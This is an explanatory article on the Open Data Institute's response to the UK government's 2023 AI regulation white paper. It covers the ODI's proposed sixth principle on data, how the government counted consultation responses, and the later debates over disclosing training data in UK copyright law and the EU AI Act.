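# The Open Data Institute's response to the UK's 2023 AI regulation white paper

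## The white paper, the consultation and the Open Data Institute

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that works on data policy, supported the UK government's 2023 plan for regulating artificial intelligence, so long as regulators and policymakers got enough money and training to carry it out. Its main request was for a sixth principle, on data, alongside the five that the government wanted regulators to apply. The government's February 2024 response kept the number of principles at five.

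### What the government proposed

The plan came out on 29 March 2023 as a white paper, the British name for a document in which ministers set out policy proposals, often before anyone has drafted a law. This one, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then under Michelle Donelan. The five principles are:

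- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work securely and reliably throughout their life, and the people responsible should keep assessing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the relevant people should know when, how and why an organisation is using an AI system, and should be able to understand how it reaches its decisions, to a degree that fits the risk.
- Fairness: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
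- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its supply and use.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to contest a decision that harms them or puts them at real risk of harm.

An earlier version of the list, in a 2022 policy paper, kept safety separate from security and robustness. The government merged them after consulting on the paper.

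Existing regulators would apply the principles, each in its own field. The government ruled out a new AI regulator, arguing that it would cause confusion and probably conflict with the work of existing regulators. It also wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In the government's example, a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar program used in medical diagnosis, and a regulator that knows the field is best placed to tell the two apart.

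At first no law would require regulators to do any of this. The government feared that rigid rules would hold back innovation, so it would issue the principles as guidance and monitor the results. Later, "when parliamentary time allows", it expected to give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to the principles. This fairly light duty would require a regulator to show that it had taken the principles into account, but the regulator could still decide that its sector needed no action on one of them. The government might never introduce the duty if monitoring suggested that regulators were managing without it. Until then the scheme would depend on regulators' existing powers, and some regulators had told the government that they lacked the legal basis even to consider the principles.

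The other obvious weakness of spreading the job across many regulators is that some risks belong to several of them and some to none. To deal with this the government proposed "central functions", meaning support that it would itself provide, at least to begin with. The white paper has seven of them:

- monitoring whether the framework works;
- helping regulators to apply the principles consistently;
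- assessing risks across the whole economy;
- helping companies with new products to find their way through the rules;
- educating businesses and the public;
- horizon scanning, or looking out for new developments in AI;
- keeping the British approach compatible with those of other countries.

The UK government listed access to data among the matters that the framework would not try to settle, an exclusion that bears directly on the ODI's main request. The list also included computing power, sustainability and the balance between the rights of content producers and AI developers. The government called these issues important and said it was taking wider action, but it left them out of the proposals it was consulting on.

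The white paper uses a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, to show how a principle would apply in practice. The company uses software to shortlist job applicants from their application forms. Such software may discriminate against groups that employers have rarely hired. Under the new framework, the equality and data protection regulators would work with the inspectorate for employment agencies on joint guidance. This could cover what the company should disclose, how to look for bias and correct it, and how an applicant could challenge the result. The company would follow the guidance, but its legal force would still come from existing equality and data protection law.

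The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, updated its advice on AI on 15 March 2023, after companies had asked it to clarify what fairness requires of an AI system. The ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection* (2023) presents the update as support for the government's intention to build fairness into AI. The ICO took a broad principle and worked out what it meant under the law it already enforced, which is the approach the white paper set out for regulators. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its formal reply to the consultation, the government cited the update as an example of what regulators had done since the white paper came out, although the ICO had published it two weeks before the white paper. The update is still a fair example of how regulators could work, but it is weaker evidence that the white paper caused them to work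 this way.

### The Open Data Institute

Sir Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and the computer scientist Sir Nigel Shadbolt founded the Open Data Institute (ODI) in 2012, according to the institute's *About the ODI*. Its original cause was open data, which anyone may use and share. The University of Southampton's *Southampton leads the world on emerging open data industry as ODI* (2012) reports that the ODI's funding included £2 million a year over five years from the Technology Strategy Board, a government body. The university, where Shadbolt was a professor, provided resources and services during the start-up phase.

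The ODI is a company limited by guarantee and puts any surplus back into its work. It earns money from consultancy, research, training, partnerships and membership fees, and receives grants from governments and philanthropies. It reports operating costs of about £7 million and a membership of more than 600 organisations. The ODI announced that one philanthropic grant, $250,000 from the Omidyar Network, went partly towards research on emerging topics in data.

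The Open Data Institute (ODI) describes itself as non-partisan and independent of government, which does not rule out taking government money. By its own account, it has received funding since 2020 from DSIT, the department that ran this consultation, and from the culture department (DCMS) for work on the National Data Strategy, the government's plan for making better use of data. The ODI and its partners in government spent the money studying data assurance, which means checks that give people grounds to trust a dataset and how its owners manage it.

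The ODI also has a commercial interest here. It wants to "ignite the data assurance market" and has been developing two products for it, one for organisations to assess their own data practices and one for assessing the risks of sharing data. The Open Data Institute's *About ODI Certificates* describes another of its services, an online tool that helps organisations assess and demonstrate the quality of the data they publish. A data quality principle for every UK regulator would presumably bring such services more customers. This does not make the argument for the principle wrong, and the ODI was pressing for trustworthy data long before the white paper. But the argument would be more convincing with support from people who do not sell data assurance.

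### How the government counted opinion

The consultation ran from 29 March to 21 June 2023 and had 33 questions, 12 with fixed answers and 21 inviting free text. They covered the principles, the legal duty, the central functions, who should bear legal responsibility for AI, and what to do about foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other products. The official consultation page, the UK government's *AI regulation* (2023), records 409 written responses and another 364 people who met officials in roundtables, workshops and other meetings. The government published its reply on 6 February 2024.

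Officials removed 50 of the 409 responses as duplicates, blanks or spam. Of the 359 that remained, 209 had come through an online survey and 150 by email. The UK government then summarised them in words, and gave most of the words a meaning:

| Wording in the reply | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| "nearly all", "most" | a substantial majority |
| "a majority", "over half" | more than 50% |
| "many" | a large number, but not over half |
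| "some" | between a tenth and a fifth |
| "a few" | a smaller number than "some" |
| "a small number" | fewer than ten respondents |

These are shares of the people who answered a given question, and not everyone answered every question. Officials counted 66 of the 150 emails together with the survey answers because they followed the survey's order. The other 84 went beyond the questions or ignored them, so officials used them only for the written summaries. Each percentage is therefore based on at most 275 responses. If all 275 had included an answer to a question, "some" would mean between 28 and 55 of them.

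The respondents were also a self-selected group. The government acknowledged that they might not represent public opinion, and noted that some organisations in the creative industries had sent identical or very similar responses, mostly about copyright. Officials gave these the same weight as any other response. They may have raised the reported number of respondents who wanted to know what data had gone into an AI model, since copyright holders have a particular reason to ask.

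An annex to the reply lists 207 respondents who used the online survey and consented to publication. The ODI is not among them. Officials analysed 209 survey responses, two of which carried no name, so the list accounts for every named response and the ODI most likely sent its response by email. The published figures do not show whether it was one of the 66 emails that officials counted or one of the 84 that they only read.

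An organisation's absence from the list does not mean that the government ignored its response. In the foreword to the reply, Donelan named Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the approach, but only Microsoft is on the list. The UK government summarised the responses by theme, mostly without naming who had argued what. Comparing the reply with each of the ODI's requests can therefore show how the government treated the subject, but not whether the ODI had any influence. Where policy did move in the ODI's direction, dozens of other respondents may have asked for the same thing.

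### What the ODI asked for

The ODI's full submission is a Google document linked from its website. The account given here rests on shorter texts that the ODI published around it: a summary of the response, a blog post in which the Open Data Institute explained its thinking, and the Open Data Institute's *Principles and power* (2023), a paper on a meeting of its members. The first two show what the ODI wanted:

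- a sixth principle centred on data, and investment in data infrastructure, by which it means datasets together with the standards, organisations, skills and rules that make them usable and trustworthy;
- transparency about the data that goes into AI, as well as about algorithms;
- funding and training for regulators, and more detail about their legal powers;
- more detail about the help that regulators would get from the central functions;
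- more attention to accountability, including ways for people to contest decisions and obtain redress;
- a government that considers its bills together, and in particular the effect on AI of the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, a reform of data protection law then before Parliament.

The ODI called the government's general approach "the right one" and liked the idea of regulators acting as close as possible to where harm occurs. It mostly asked the government to finish its own design, and only the proposed principle on data would have changed the framework itself.

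The ODI's members were less sure of the approach. On 13 June 2023, about a week before the consultation closed, the ODI held an online roundtable for them to inform its response. Participants came from regulators, large and small technology companies, and civil society groups. Asked whether the government had chosen the right approach, they were spread evenly between "fundamental problems" and "seems about right". The sceptics pointed to confusion between regulators, the lack of new powers and how little the white paper said about the data behind AI models. Even those who liked a sector-by-sector approach worried about coordination. Members broadly supported the five principles, though several could not work out where data belonged among them. One first put it under fairness, then decided it was broader than that.

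## The proposal for a sixth principle on data

The Open Data Institute called the sixth principle its "key ask". In the blog post that explained its thinking, the Open Data Institute described what such a principle should achieve but did not propose a wording. It had several aims:

- Regulators would work more actively to ensure that datasets are of high quality.
- They would be better able to manage the power that companies gain by accumulating data, which the ODI expected to keep growing.
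- Organisations would have more encouragement to give access to data, to share it, and to make datasets interoperable, so that people can combine data from different sources.
- Data literacy, data assurance and data standards would get more attention.

The Open Data Institute's idea of data literacy includes both technical skill and thinking critically about data and the effects of collecting, using and sharing it.

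Regulators would have to do very different things to meet these aims. A medicines regulator could tell the makers of diagnostic software which kinds of patient their training records must cover. It is much less clear what the same regulator could do about a few large companies holding most of the world's data, or about how well the public understands statistics. The aims also conflict in places. The ODI wants data to be as open as possible but also wants sensitive data to stay protected, and a short principle would leave each regulator to find the balance.

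### Testing the argument

The ODI's case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems depend on data.
2. Flaws in the data become flaws in the systems.
3. The five principles do not make data anyone's job.
4. Regulators therefore need a separate principle on data.

Sir Nigel Shadbolt, the ODI's chair, had told MPs about AI's dependence on data five weeks before the white paper came out. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) lists him as a witness on 22 February. The ODI quotes him as telling the committee that "for the algorithms, their feedstock—their absolute requirement—is data".

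The government did not dispute that AI depends on data, and its white paper described AI systems as working by inferring patterns and connections in data. But this dependence does little to support the ODI's case for a separate principle. In its 2024 reply, the government attributed AI's progress to more computing power and more efficient algorithms as well as more data. Modern AI models need computer chips as much as they need data, so if dependence were enough to justify a principle, there should also be one on chips.

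The claim that flawed data makes flawed systems supports the argument more strongly, because it connects data to harm. Shadbolt's example was a language model trained on social media, whose problems are easy to predict. The government's white paper gives similar examples. In one, a tool for assessing loan applicants learns from incomplete or biased data, and the lender offers people different terms according to their race or gender. In another, misleading information in its training data leads a chatbot to produce harmful instructions.

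The Open Data Institute acknowledged that bias can also come from how people design a system, how they use it and who uses it. Good data therefore does not guarantee a good system. For example, a bank could train a model on excellent records and then use it for a decision to which those records are irrelevant.

The white paper's explanation of its five principles mentions data several times, so the premise that nobody is responsible for data is only half true. Under transparency, the UK government wanted regulators to have enough information about a system's inputs as well as its outputs. Under fairness, it expected anyone who uses personal data to design, train or run an AI system to comply with data protection law, which the ICO already enforces. Fairness also includes competition law, so the principles partly cover the power of companies with large stores of data.

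But none of the five principles directly addresses whether a dataset is complete, up to date or suitable for the system being built with it. A conscientious regulator might consider this under fairness or safety, but another could apply all five principles without considering it. The ODI was right that there was a gap, though it was narrower than its case suggests.

Even if all three premises are true, the government could have addressed data quality without a separate principle, by writing it into the guidance on the existing five or assigning it to the central functions. The best reason for a separate principle is that sharing and interoperability do not fit under any of the five. But that is also a reason to deal with them outside the framework, since the government had excluded access to data from the start.

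### What the members said

The ODI had asked its members some of these questions at the June 2023 roundtable, where participants wrote comments on a shared online whiteboard. For several questions they placed their comments along a line between two opposing answers, and they later split into four discussion groups. The ODI published the comments without names, some with a "+1" or "+2" beside them, presumably to mark agreement. The paper is therefore useful for seeing the range of views but not for measuring how common each one was, and ODI members are more likely than most people to think that data matters.

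Several members wanted the principles to say more about data. One argued that AI innovation needs accessible, high-quality public datasets and that regulators should help provide them. Another thought the principles did little to address the market power that comes from accumulating data. A third tentatively suggested a principle on data access and usage. Someone else called data quality a "grey area" and asked who was responsible for it.

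One member thought a focus on access was too narrow and recommended the Five Safes, an existing framework for the use of data. The member summarised it as covering the nature of the data, its use, the people affected, the setting and the outputs.

These comments resemble the ODI's later proposal, and the ODI said the meeting had been invaluable to its response, but they do not show that the members as a group endorsed a sixth principle. At least one participant objected to the whole direction, arguing that if AI differs from other technology, it is because of its social implications, so the principles should centre on society more than on data or technology. That comment got a "+1". A similar comment appeared when the ODI asked whether the principles would cover the risks of AI. Most comments on that question leaned towards no, and members were worried about harm to communities and marginalised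 groups, and about the environment.

The ODI could reply that bad data is one way AI harms marginalised groups, so a principle on data would also serve society. That is a fair answer on discrimination, but better datasets will not reduce the electricity that AI uses, and a system with excellent data can still put people out of work or help a government watch them. A regulator with limited time might also find it easier to check a company's paperwork about data than to find out how its system affects people.

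### Inputs, outcomes and legal force

A related objection is that data does not belong among the principles because it is an input. The UK government said it would regulate AI according to the outcomes AI was likely to produce in a particular use. On this view, if a system turns out to be safe and fair, a regulator would have no reason to care what data went into it.

One good reply is that the existing list is not purely about outcomes. The accountability and governance principle is about how organisations manage AI, and the government wanted it applied throughout a system's life, including during training. Another is that the government was willing to call for controls on data when the stakes seemed high enough. Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it published nine processes for companies building the most advanced models. One was "Data Input Controls and Audits", which means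 finding and managing training data likely to give a model dangerous capabilities. This was voluntary and had a narrower purpose than the ODI's proposal, but it rests on the same idea, that it can be better to check the data than to wait for the result.

Data quality also suits a framework that leaves the details to each sector, because the same dataset may be good enough for one use and useless for another. Records from a single hospital might be adequate for planning its staff rota but not for training a diagnostic tool for use across the country. One discussion group at the roundtable suggested such sector guidance, with representative datasets in healthcare as the example. The objection about inputs is much stronger against the ODI's other aims. Encouraging companies to share data, or limiting how much they accumulate, is economic policy for a whole market and would be difficult to apply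 to one use of AI at a time.

A more practical objection is that a sixth principle might have changed very little. The five began as guidance without legal force, and the sixth presumably would have too. One roundtable participant who had worked with a regulator doubted that even a legal duty to have due regard to the principles, which would be stronger than guidance, would be enough. This person told the Open Data Institute that an overloaded regulator would attend to its existing legal duties first.

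The ODI's best answer is probably that a list of principles affects what regulators work on. If a regulator writes guidance with a heading for each principle, adding a sixth principle on data means someone has to write that section. This would have been a real but modest gain, and it would have depended on the regulator having someone who knew about data.

### Analysis: the recruitment tool

The UK government's 2024 reply contains a fictional case, written to illustrate legal liability, that is also useful for testing the proposal. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British company, Quantum Talent Technologies. The tool shortlists candidates from their application forms and rejects a Ms Smith, who is clearly suitable for the job. The recruiting manager cannot give her a satisfactory explanation, so she files a discrimination claim. The investigation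 shows that the tool discriminates. Quantum built it on a foundation model from a company outside the UK, and the training data included biased historical employment records.

The government did not go through the five principles one at a time for this case. Doing so is a matter of analysis, and neither the government nor the ODI is responsible for the results:

| Principle | What it would do in Ms Smith's case |
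|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Probably little, since the tool may have worked just as its makers intended |
| Transparency and explainability | Help her learn that software had rejected her, and give regulators information about the tool's inputs |
| Fairness | Apply directly, because the tool discriminates |
| Accountability and governance | Require clear responsibility along the supply chain, although the law commonly holds the last company liable |
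| Contestability and redress | Support her challenge, although the white paper created no new route for making one |

The fairness principle, one of the five, directly covers the discrimination, but nobody looks at the employment records until Ms Smith has lost the job and brought a claim. By then, the tool may well have rejected other people who never complained. Of the companies involved, the accountancy firm knew the least about the data, yet the law is most likely to hold it liable.

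A principle on data could make the check happen earlier. The equality regulator might expect Quantum to find out whose applications the records covered, and how past employers had treated different groups, before it sold anything. The regulator might also expect buyers to ask for this information. An accountancy firm cannot examine a foundation model, but it could read an independent assessment of the data.

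A regulator could ask for much of this under the existing five principles. The white paper's imagined joint guidance for Good AI Recruitment Limited might also have covered due diligence on suppliers and referred companies to an international standard on reducing bias. If a regulator did all of this, a sixth principle would add little in Ms Smith's case, mainly making the work harder to skip. It also would not give British regulators any more power over the foreign company that made the foundation model.

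The case also shows that the principle's effect would depend on what "high quality" means. The employment records could be complete and correct in every entry and still reflect biased hiring, and a tool that learned from them would learn that bias. A useful principle would have to require data to be suitable for its purpose as well as correct.

Checking the results is also difficult, because someone needs to know the applicants' ethnicity to find out whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently. In the white paper, the UK government gave this need for sensitive personal data as an example of how two principles might conflict. A sixth principle that encouraged access to data would make the conflict more visible, but it would not give regulators a way to settle it.

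### The government's answer

The ODI was not the only respondent to ask for a principle on data. The UK government's consultation included a question about what, if anything, was missing from the principles. Many respondents wanted more explicit mention of human rights. Some raised operational resilience, including cyber security and the risk of relying too heavily on AI, and the government recorded that a similar number wanted specific principles on data quality and international alignment. However, a majority thought the five principles would cover the risks if regulators implemented them effectively.

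Respondents also raised data when the government asked what else would help businesses use AI confidently. They said more work was needed to give businesses access to high-quality, diverse and ethically sourced data.

The UK government kept to five principles. It said it had left out human rights and sustainability because existing law already bound regulators on aspects of both. It also said the principles "already cover" the issues that respondents had linked to data protection, through transparency, fairness and accountability, and pointed to existing data protection law and the ICO's guidance on AI. In its reply on the principles, it listed data quality among the requests but did not answer that request directly. It did not address the point about access to high-quality data in its reply on help for businesses either.

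Data protection and data quality overlap, but they are different. Data protection law governs the use of information about identifiable people in order to protect them. Data quality concerns whether any data, personal or not, is good enough for its purpose. Records of faults in railway track may contain no personal data, so data protection law would not apply to them, yet gaps in those records could make an AI inspection tool dangerous. A company can also collect personal data lawfully and still end up with a dataset that leaves out half the people its product will affect.

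Data protection and data quality sometimes conflict. Data protection law includes a rule of data minimisation, under which an organisation should not use more personal data than it needs, but a developer trying to make a dataset representative will often want more. The two overlap on accuracy, which the law requires for personal data, so the government's answer addressed only part of the request.

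The Open Data Institute published its reaction in the same week. It recalled its request for a sixth principle, hoped that the government's approach would come to include "a stronger recognition of the importance of data in AI", and urged a more data-centric approach. It did not challenge the claim that the existing principles already covered the issue. This was a missed opportunity, because the ODI was well placed to point out that the government had answered a question about data quality with a statement about data protection.

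### Later work on data

The ODI left the sixth principle out of some of its other writing on AI. Its *Large language models*, a response to a separate consultation, repeats Shadbolt's remark about feedstock, but the key recommendations are about oversight and transparency, horizon scanning, and bringing more voices into the governance of AI. According to Computer Weekly, the ODI also drew up six principles for the European Union, all of them about data. They include strong data infrastructure, open data, and data knowledge and skills, and one deals with power imbalances and wider access. These principles cover data policy as a whole, and many of the ODI's aims for the sixth principle fit better there than in a list for AI regulators.

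In Britain, the ODI has turned some of its attention to the National Data Library, a government project on public sector data infrastructure. Its *Consultation responses* lists two submissions calling for an "AI-ready" library, one of them for the government's AI Action Plan. Such a library could do some of what the ODI wanted from a sixth principle by making good public data easier for AI developers to find and use. But developers also use other data. The library would not give a regulator a reason to examine the employment records behind a private company's recruitment tool, or reduce the power of companies that already hold huge amounts of data.

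The government came closer to the ODI's concerns on 15 July 2026, when it opened a call for evidence on how data rules work in practice. The UK government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026) covers personal and non-personal data, and one of its five themes is data quality, accuracy and their downstream effects. Here the government asked organisations how they check their data's quality and what standards or outside audits they use, and it named completeness, timeliness and relevance among the things that matter. Another theme covers data access and interoperability, and the government said the evidence might inform its work on the National Data Library.

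This is a much fuller treatment of data quality than the government gave in 2024, and it lends some support to the ODI's view that the subject needed separate attention. However, it is still only a set of questions, and the government was also looking for rules that hinder the use of data, so the result could as easily be lighter regulation as closer scrutiny of datasets. None of the five themes covers the market power that comes from accumulating data.

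The call closed on 9 September 2026, by which time Andy Burnham had replaced Sir Keir Starmer as prime minister. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* says it is unclear whether the new government will take the work further. In a parallel call for evidence, the government asked whether public bodies should charge more than the marginal cost when others re-use their data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT consults on data transfers, AI and re-use of public sector data*. Higher charges would raise money for those bodies but make public data harder for small companies and researchers to afford, so this second call could lead away from what the ODI wanted.

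None of these measures achieves what the ODI wanted from a sixth principle, which was for every regulator to treat the data behind an AI system as part of its job. The library is about supplying data, and the call for evidence might lead to new rules or to none. The question of power is the least settled. The ODI has kept returning to it, and its *In conversation with Sir Nigel Shadbolt* puts who holds the training data, and who gains from it, among the most important questions about AI.

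## Transparency about training data

The ODI and the government both wanted AI to be more transparent, but transparency can mean several things. An organisation can tell people that it is using AI, or explain how a system reached a decision. A developer can also disclose its training data, the text, images or records from which it built a model. The government's 2024 reply included a fictional job applicant, Ms Smith. A notice on the application form would have told her that software was sorting the candidates, and an explanation might have shown which of her answers counted against her. Only information about the training data would have revealed the biased employment records behind the tool.

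The white paper's first consultation question was originally whether requiring that people be told when AI is in use would "adequately ensure transparency". The UK government then issued a correction slip, and in its 2024 reply the question is only whether the requirement would "improve transparency", which is much easier to agree with. A majority agreed, but one of the government's summaries uses the original wording, so it is hard to tell which version they agreed with.

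The ODI also asked for openness about data. In its 2023 blog post, it called greater transparency about algorithms "vital – but not sufficient". It also wanted more public and political awareness, ways to contest decisions and obtain redress, and regulators with the ability and the "teeth" to do their jobs. This seems right, since publishing the faults in a dataset doesn't help the people they affect unless somebody has the power to act on them. The ODI did not specify in the post which facts about a dataset a developer should publish, or who should receive them.

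### What developers could disclose

The ODI set out the details later, in a policy paper published before the 2024 general election. The Open Data Institute took its list from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers assess how open the major AI developers are. Under this list, a developer would disclose:

- the size of the dataset and where it came from;
- who created the data, and how;
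- what the developer added, and what it filtered out, such as harmful content;
- whether the data includes copyrighted material, and under what licence others can use it;
- any personal information in it.

The ODI wanted transparency about training data at more than one stage of development. In pre-training, developers train a large model on a huge and often messy collection of data. In fine-tuning, they or their customers adapt the model with a smaller, more specialised set. The ODI expected most British companies to fine-tune models rather than train their own, so a rule covering only pre-training would miss much of what happens in Britain. The rule would still need to cover pre-training, because those datasets are the most likely to contain harmful or copyrighted material. The ODI also expected disclosure to extend eventually to the data that a finished system looks up while answering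 a question.

Different people need different parts of this information. A regulator checking whether a developer had complied with the law could look at confidential records that the developer would never publish. A novelist or photographer would want to know whether a model had learned from their work so that they could ask for payment or go to court, and a general description of the dataset is not much use for that. A company buying a recruitment tool needs to know whose applications the training data covers and which groups are missing, and has little need for a list of files.

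Most people would benefit indirectly, through researchers and journalists who examine what developers publish. The ODI argued that people are far more likely to trust a system if they understand how its makers developed it. Disclosure could also reduce trust, for instance by showing that a company had collected people's photographs without asking. That would still be a good outcome if the distrust were deserved.

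In its 2023 evidence on large language models, the Open Data Institute (ODI) recommended transparency about both data and models, with information tailored to different audiences. In its 2024 paper, the ODI went further and asked the incoming government for mandatory reporting in a standard form, so that regulators could compare models. It also wanted the government to use the documentation tools that developers had already built, such as Hugging Face's Dataset Cards, which describe what a dataset contains.

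### How much developers disclose

In *AI Data Transparency*, Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024) also tried to measure the problem by studying AI systems that had already caused public concern. Four of the five authors worked at the ODI. From 135 recorded incidents, they found 54 systems to examine, but could identify the underlying model for only 25. These scored an average of two on ten indicators of openness about data, and none disclosed anything about licensing. The ODI's own summary of the study reported that fewer than 40% of the models scored met any given indicator.

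The study is good evidence that developers publish little, at least about systems that have caused incidents. It is not evidence that secrecy causes incidents, because the researchers did not compare these systems with systems that had caused none. The scores also measure what developers publish rather than the quality of their data, so a company that kept excellent records but published none of them would score zero.

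For a later project, the AI Data Transparency Index, the Open Data Institute assessed the providers of 22 models. It rated five as highly mature, six as medium and eleven as low. The top five had detailed, accessible documentation and explained their development decisions. This shows that some developers can be this transparent, though they may be the ones with the least to lose from it.

The ODI had a chance to turn these ideas into practical rules in the European Union, whose AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A code of practice helps the companies to meet them. The ODI took part in three of the four working groups on the code, according to Computer Weekly's *ODI tells EU to balance AI safeguards with innovation promotion*, and sent in two rounds of feedback. By this stage its requests had become very specific. The Open Data Institute wanted developers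 to:

- name the companies they hired to label or prepare data;
- state who owns the rights in a dataset, what uses the owners allow and any limits on them;
- describe datasets in a standard format that computers can read;
- report how they collected the data, who took part and whether they followed ethical guidelines.

The formats the ODI recommended included Croissant, a standard for describing datasets. Croissant was an obvious choice, but the ODI co-chairs its working group and was again recommending something it had helped to make.

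### The government's answer in 2024

Many respondents to the white paper consultation wanted developers to report the data, computing power and other inputs used in their systems. They worried about whether the data was good enough, lawfully obtained and suited to the uses other companies would make of it. Around a fifth of those who answered the questions on foundation models had similar concerns. Some of them said it was unclear who should decide whether data was appropriate for a particular use, which is close to the ODI's argument for a sixth principle. Respondents also pointed out that training data had no clear definition, technical standards or benchmarks.

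The UK government responded with two tentative promises, one of them to copyright holders. The Intellectual Property Office had brought them together with AI developers to write a voluntary code on copyright, but by February 2024 it was clear that the two sides would not agree on one. The government said ministers would take over the talks and explore ways for copyright holders to find out whether developers were using their work.

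The other promise concerned highly capable general-purpose AI, the government's term for models that can do a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the most advanced models of the day. The government was still exploring "if and how" to place legal duties on the few companies that build them, possibly including transparency about training data, and planned an update by the end of 2024.

Together, these promises covered less than the ODI wanted. If a developer told a novelist that its model had been trained on her books, a hospital would still not know whether the model's medical data was any good. The possible duties would have helped more with that, but they would have applied only to a handful of the largest developers. A small British company that trained a recruitment tool on its own records would have had nothing to disclose under either measure.

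A private member's bill introduced in the House of Lords in November 2023 went much further. It would have required AI companies to report on their training data to a new AI Authority, obtain informed consent when collecting data, and undergo audits. The Lords debated the bill in March 2024, but it fell when the parliamentary session ended in May. The ODI described such legislation as an ambitious but worthwhile goal for the next government.

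### The copyright dispute

Under the Labour government elected in July 2024, the debate about disclosure became mostly about copyright. A consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The government's preferred option was to let developers copy works to train AI unless the owner had opted out, alongside more transparency. Many in the creative industries objected that they needed disclosure whether or not the law changed. This was reasonable, since authors cannot enforce existing copyright law if they do not know that a company has copied their books.

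The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the 11,520 responses to the consultation. More than 90% of those who answered the question wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training material. However, most responses reflected the views of the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters, so the figure shows agreement within those industries rather than public opinion. Technology companies also supported transparency in general, but wanted it to be voluntary and less detailed.

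Meanwhile, Parliament was debating the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and transparency about the use of copyright works became one of the main points of dispute. The result was a compromise, as Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, describes it. Ministers had to study the question and report back. Three sections of the Act deal with this:

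| Section | What ministers had to publish | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | An economic impact assessment of the options | 18 March 2026 |
| 136 | A report on the use of copyright works in developing AI, including transparency | 18 March 2026 |
| 137 | A statement of progress on the other two | 15 December 2025 |

Ministers had nine months from 19 June 2025, the day the Act passed, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*. They took the full nine months. These sections required ministers to write documents but did not require developers to disclose anything.

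Treating disclosure as a copyright matter also left out much of what the ODI had asked for. The ICO noted in its consultation response that training material may include personal data. People whose medical details or photographs are in a dataset have an interest in knowing about it even if they own no copyright. A company assessing whether a model will work for its customers also has an interest in knowing what data the model was trained on.

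### Objections to disclosure

Developers' most common reason for withholding information about training data is commercial. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to describe how it had built its dataset, citing competition and safety. The choice and preparation of data can be a real advantage over rivals, so the commercial reason deserves some weight. But a developer can say whether a dataset contains personal information without revealing how it cleaned the data. Some respondents to the copyright consultation suggested two levels of disclosure, with a public list of datasets and more detail for a copyright holder checking for a specific breach. Many respondents to the white paper had similarly thought that complex technical information should go to regulators and independent verifiers rather than the public. Limiting who sees the detail addresses most of the objection about trade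 secrets, provided that developers cannot decide for themselves what counts as a trade secret.

Small companies are more worried about the cost. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, told the UK government that identifying individual works would require manual checking that start-ups could not afford. Many in the creative industries replied that developers must already know what they used and would only have to keep a record. This is too optimistic, because a Washington Post investigation cited in the Open Data Institute's 2024 paper found that many companies did not document their training data even internally, for fear of what they might find. Those companies would have to do more than keep a record, but their fear is a poor reason to exempt them.

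The ODI suggested that the EU code let small and medium-sized companies give approximate figures for some requirements. Hugging Face, which hosts datasets for other developers, said that documentation need not be a heavy burden with the right tools, and that well-documented datasets were the most downloaded. This could be because documentation attracts users, or because people document popular datasets more carefully.

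The size of the datasets is a bigger obstacle. A model may learn from billions of items, and a single web page can contain several works with different owners. Reliable records of who owns what often do not exist, and developers do not use everything they collect. A complete list of works is therefore very difficult to produce, but that does not justify withholding the names of the main datasets or the websites from which a developer copied the most. The difficulty is a weak objection to the ODI's 2024 list, because its items mostly describe whole datasets, and a stronger one to the demands of copyright holders who want to trace each work.

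Developers could also publish a great deal of information that nobody can use. Most people could not make sense of a file listing a billion web addresses, and a statement that a model learned from "publicly available internet data" would be readable but almost useless. The ODI proposed tailoring information to its audience and putting the technical parts in a form that software can search. This would help researchers and regulators if they have the time and skill to look. Members of a technical working group on transparency, which the government held in late 2025, generally agreed that disclosure should be meaningful and actionable, but could not agree on how detailed it would have to be.

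### Britain and the European Union

In its March 2026 report, the UK government did not choose between these positions. It confirmed that UK law did not require developers to publish information about the copyright works they had used or how they had obtained them. It agreed that more transparency would help copyright holders, and it dropped its preference for an exception with an opt-out. On disclosure, however, it proposed to develop best practice with industry and other experts and to keep monitoring what other countries did. The work on best practice would inform any future legislation. No binding duty to disclose appears to have followed by December 2026.

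Best practice may not be enough, because the last attempt at a voluntary agreement between developers and copyright holders failed. The main difference now is that many developers have to publish some of this information anyway to sell in the European Union.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The rules for these models took effect in August 2025. A template, which the European Commission's AI Office had published on 24 July, asks for:

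- the types of data, such as text or images, with the size of each, the languages and the dates of acquisition;
- the main publicly available datasets, with a link or other identifier for the large ones;
- the web crawlers, or programs that copy material from websites, which the developer used, and their purpose;
- whether the developer used data from its own customers, or data generated artificially;
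- what the developer did to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content.

Providers do not have to list individual works or reveal trade secrets. Before the template came out, many in the British creative industries said they expected the EU's approach to be ineffective. A photographer could learn from a summary that a model was trained on a particular collection of images, but would still have to search the collection for her own. The summary is more useful to a regulator or a business customer, and it covers much of the ODI's 2024 list. Neither the list nor the template, as the UK government describes it, directly covers whether the data is representative of the people a system will affect. The ODI came closer to this in its feedback on the EU code by suggesting that developers document how they detect and reduce bias.

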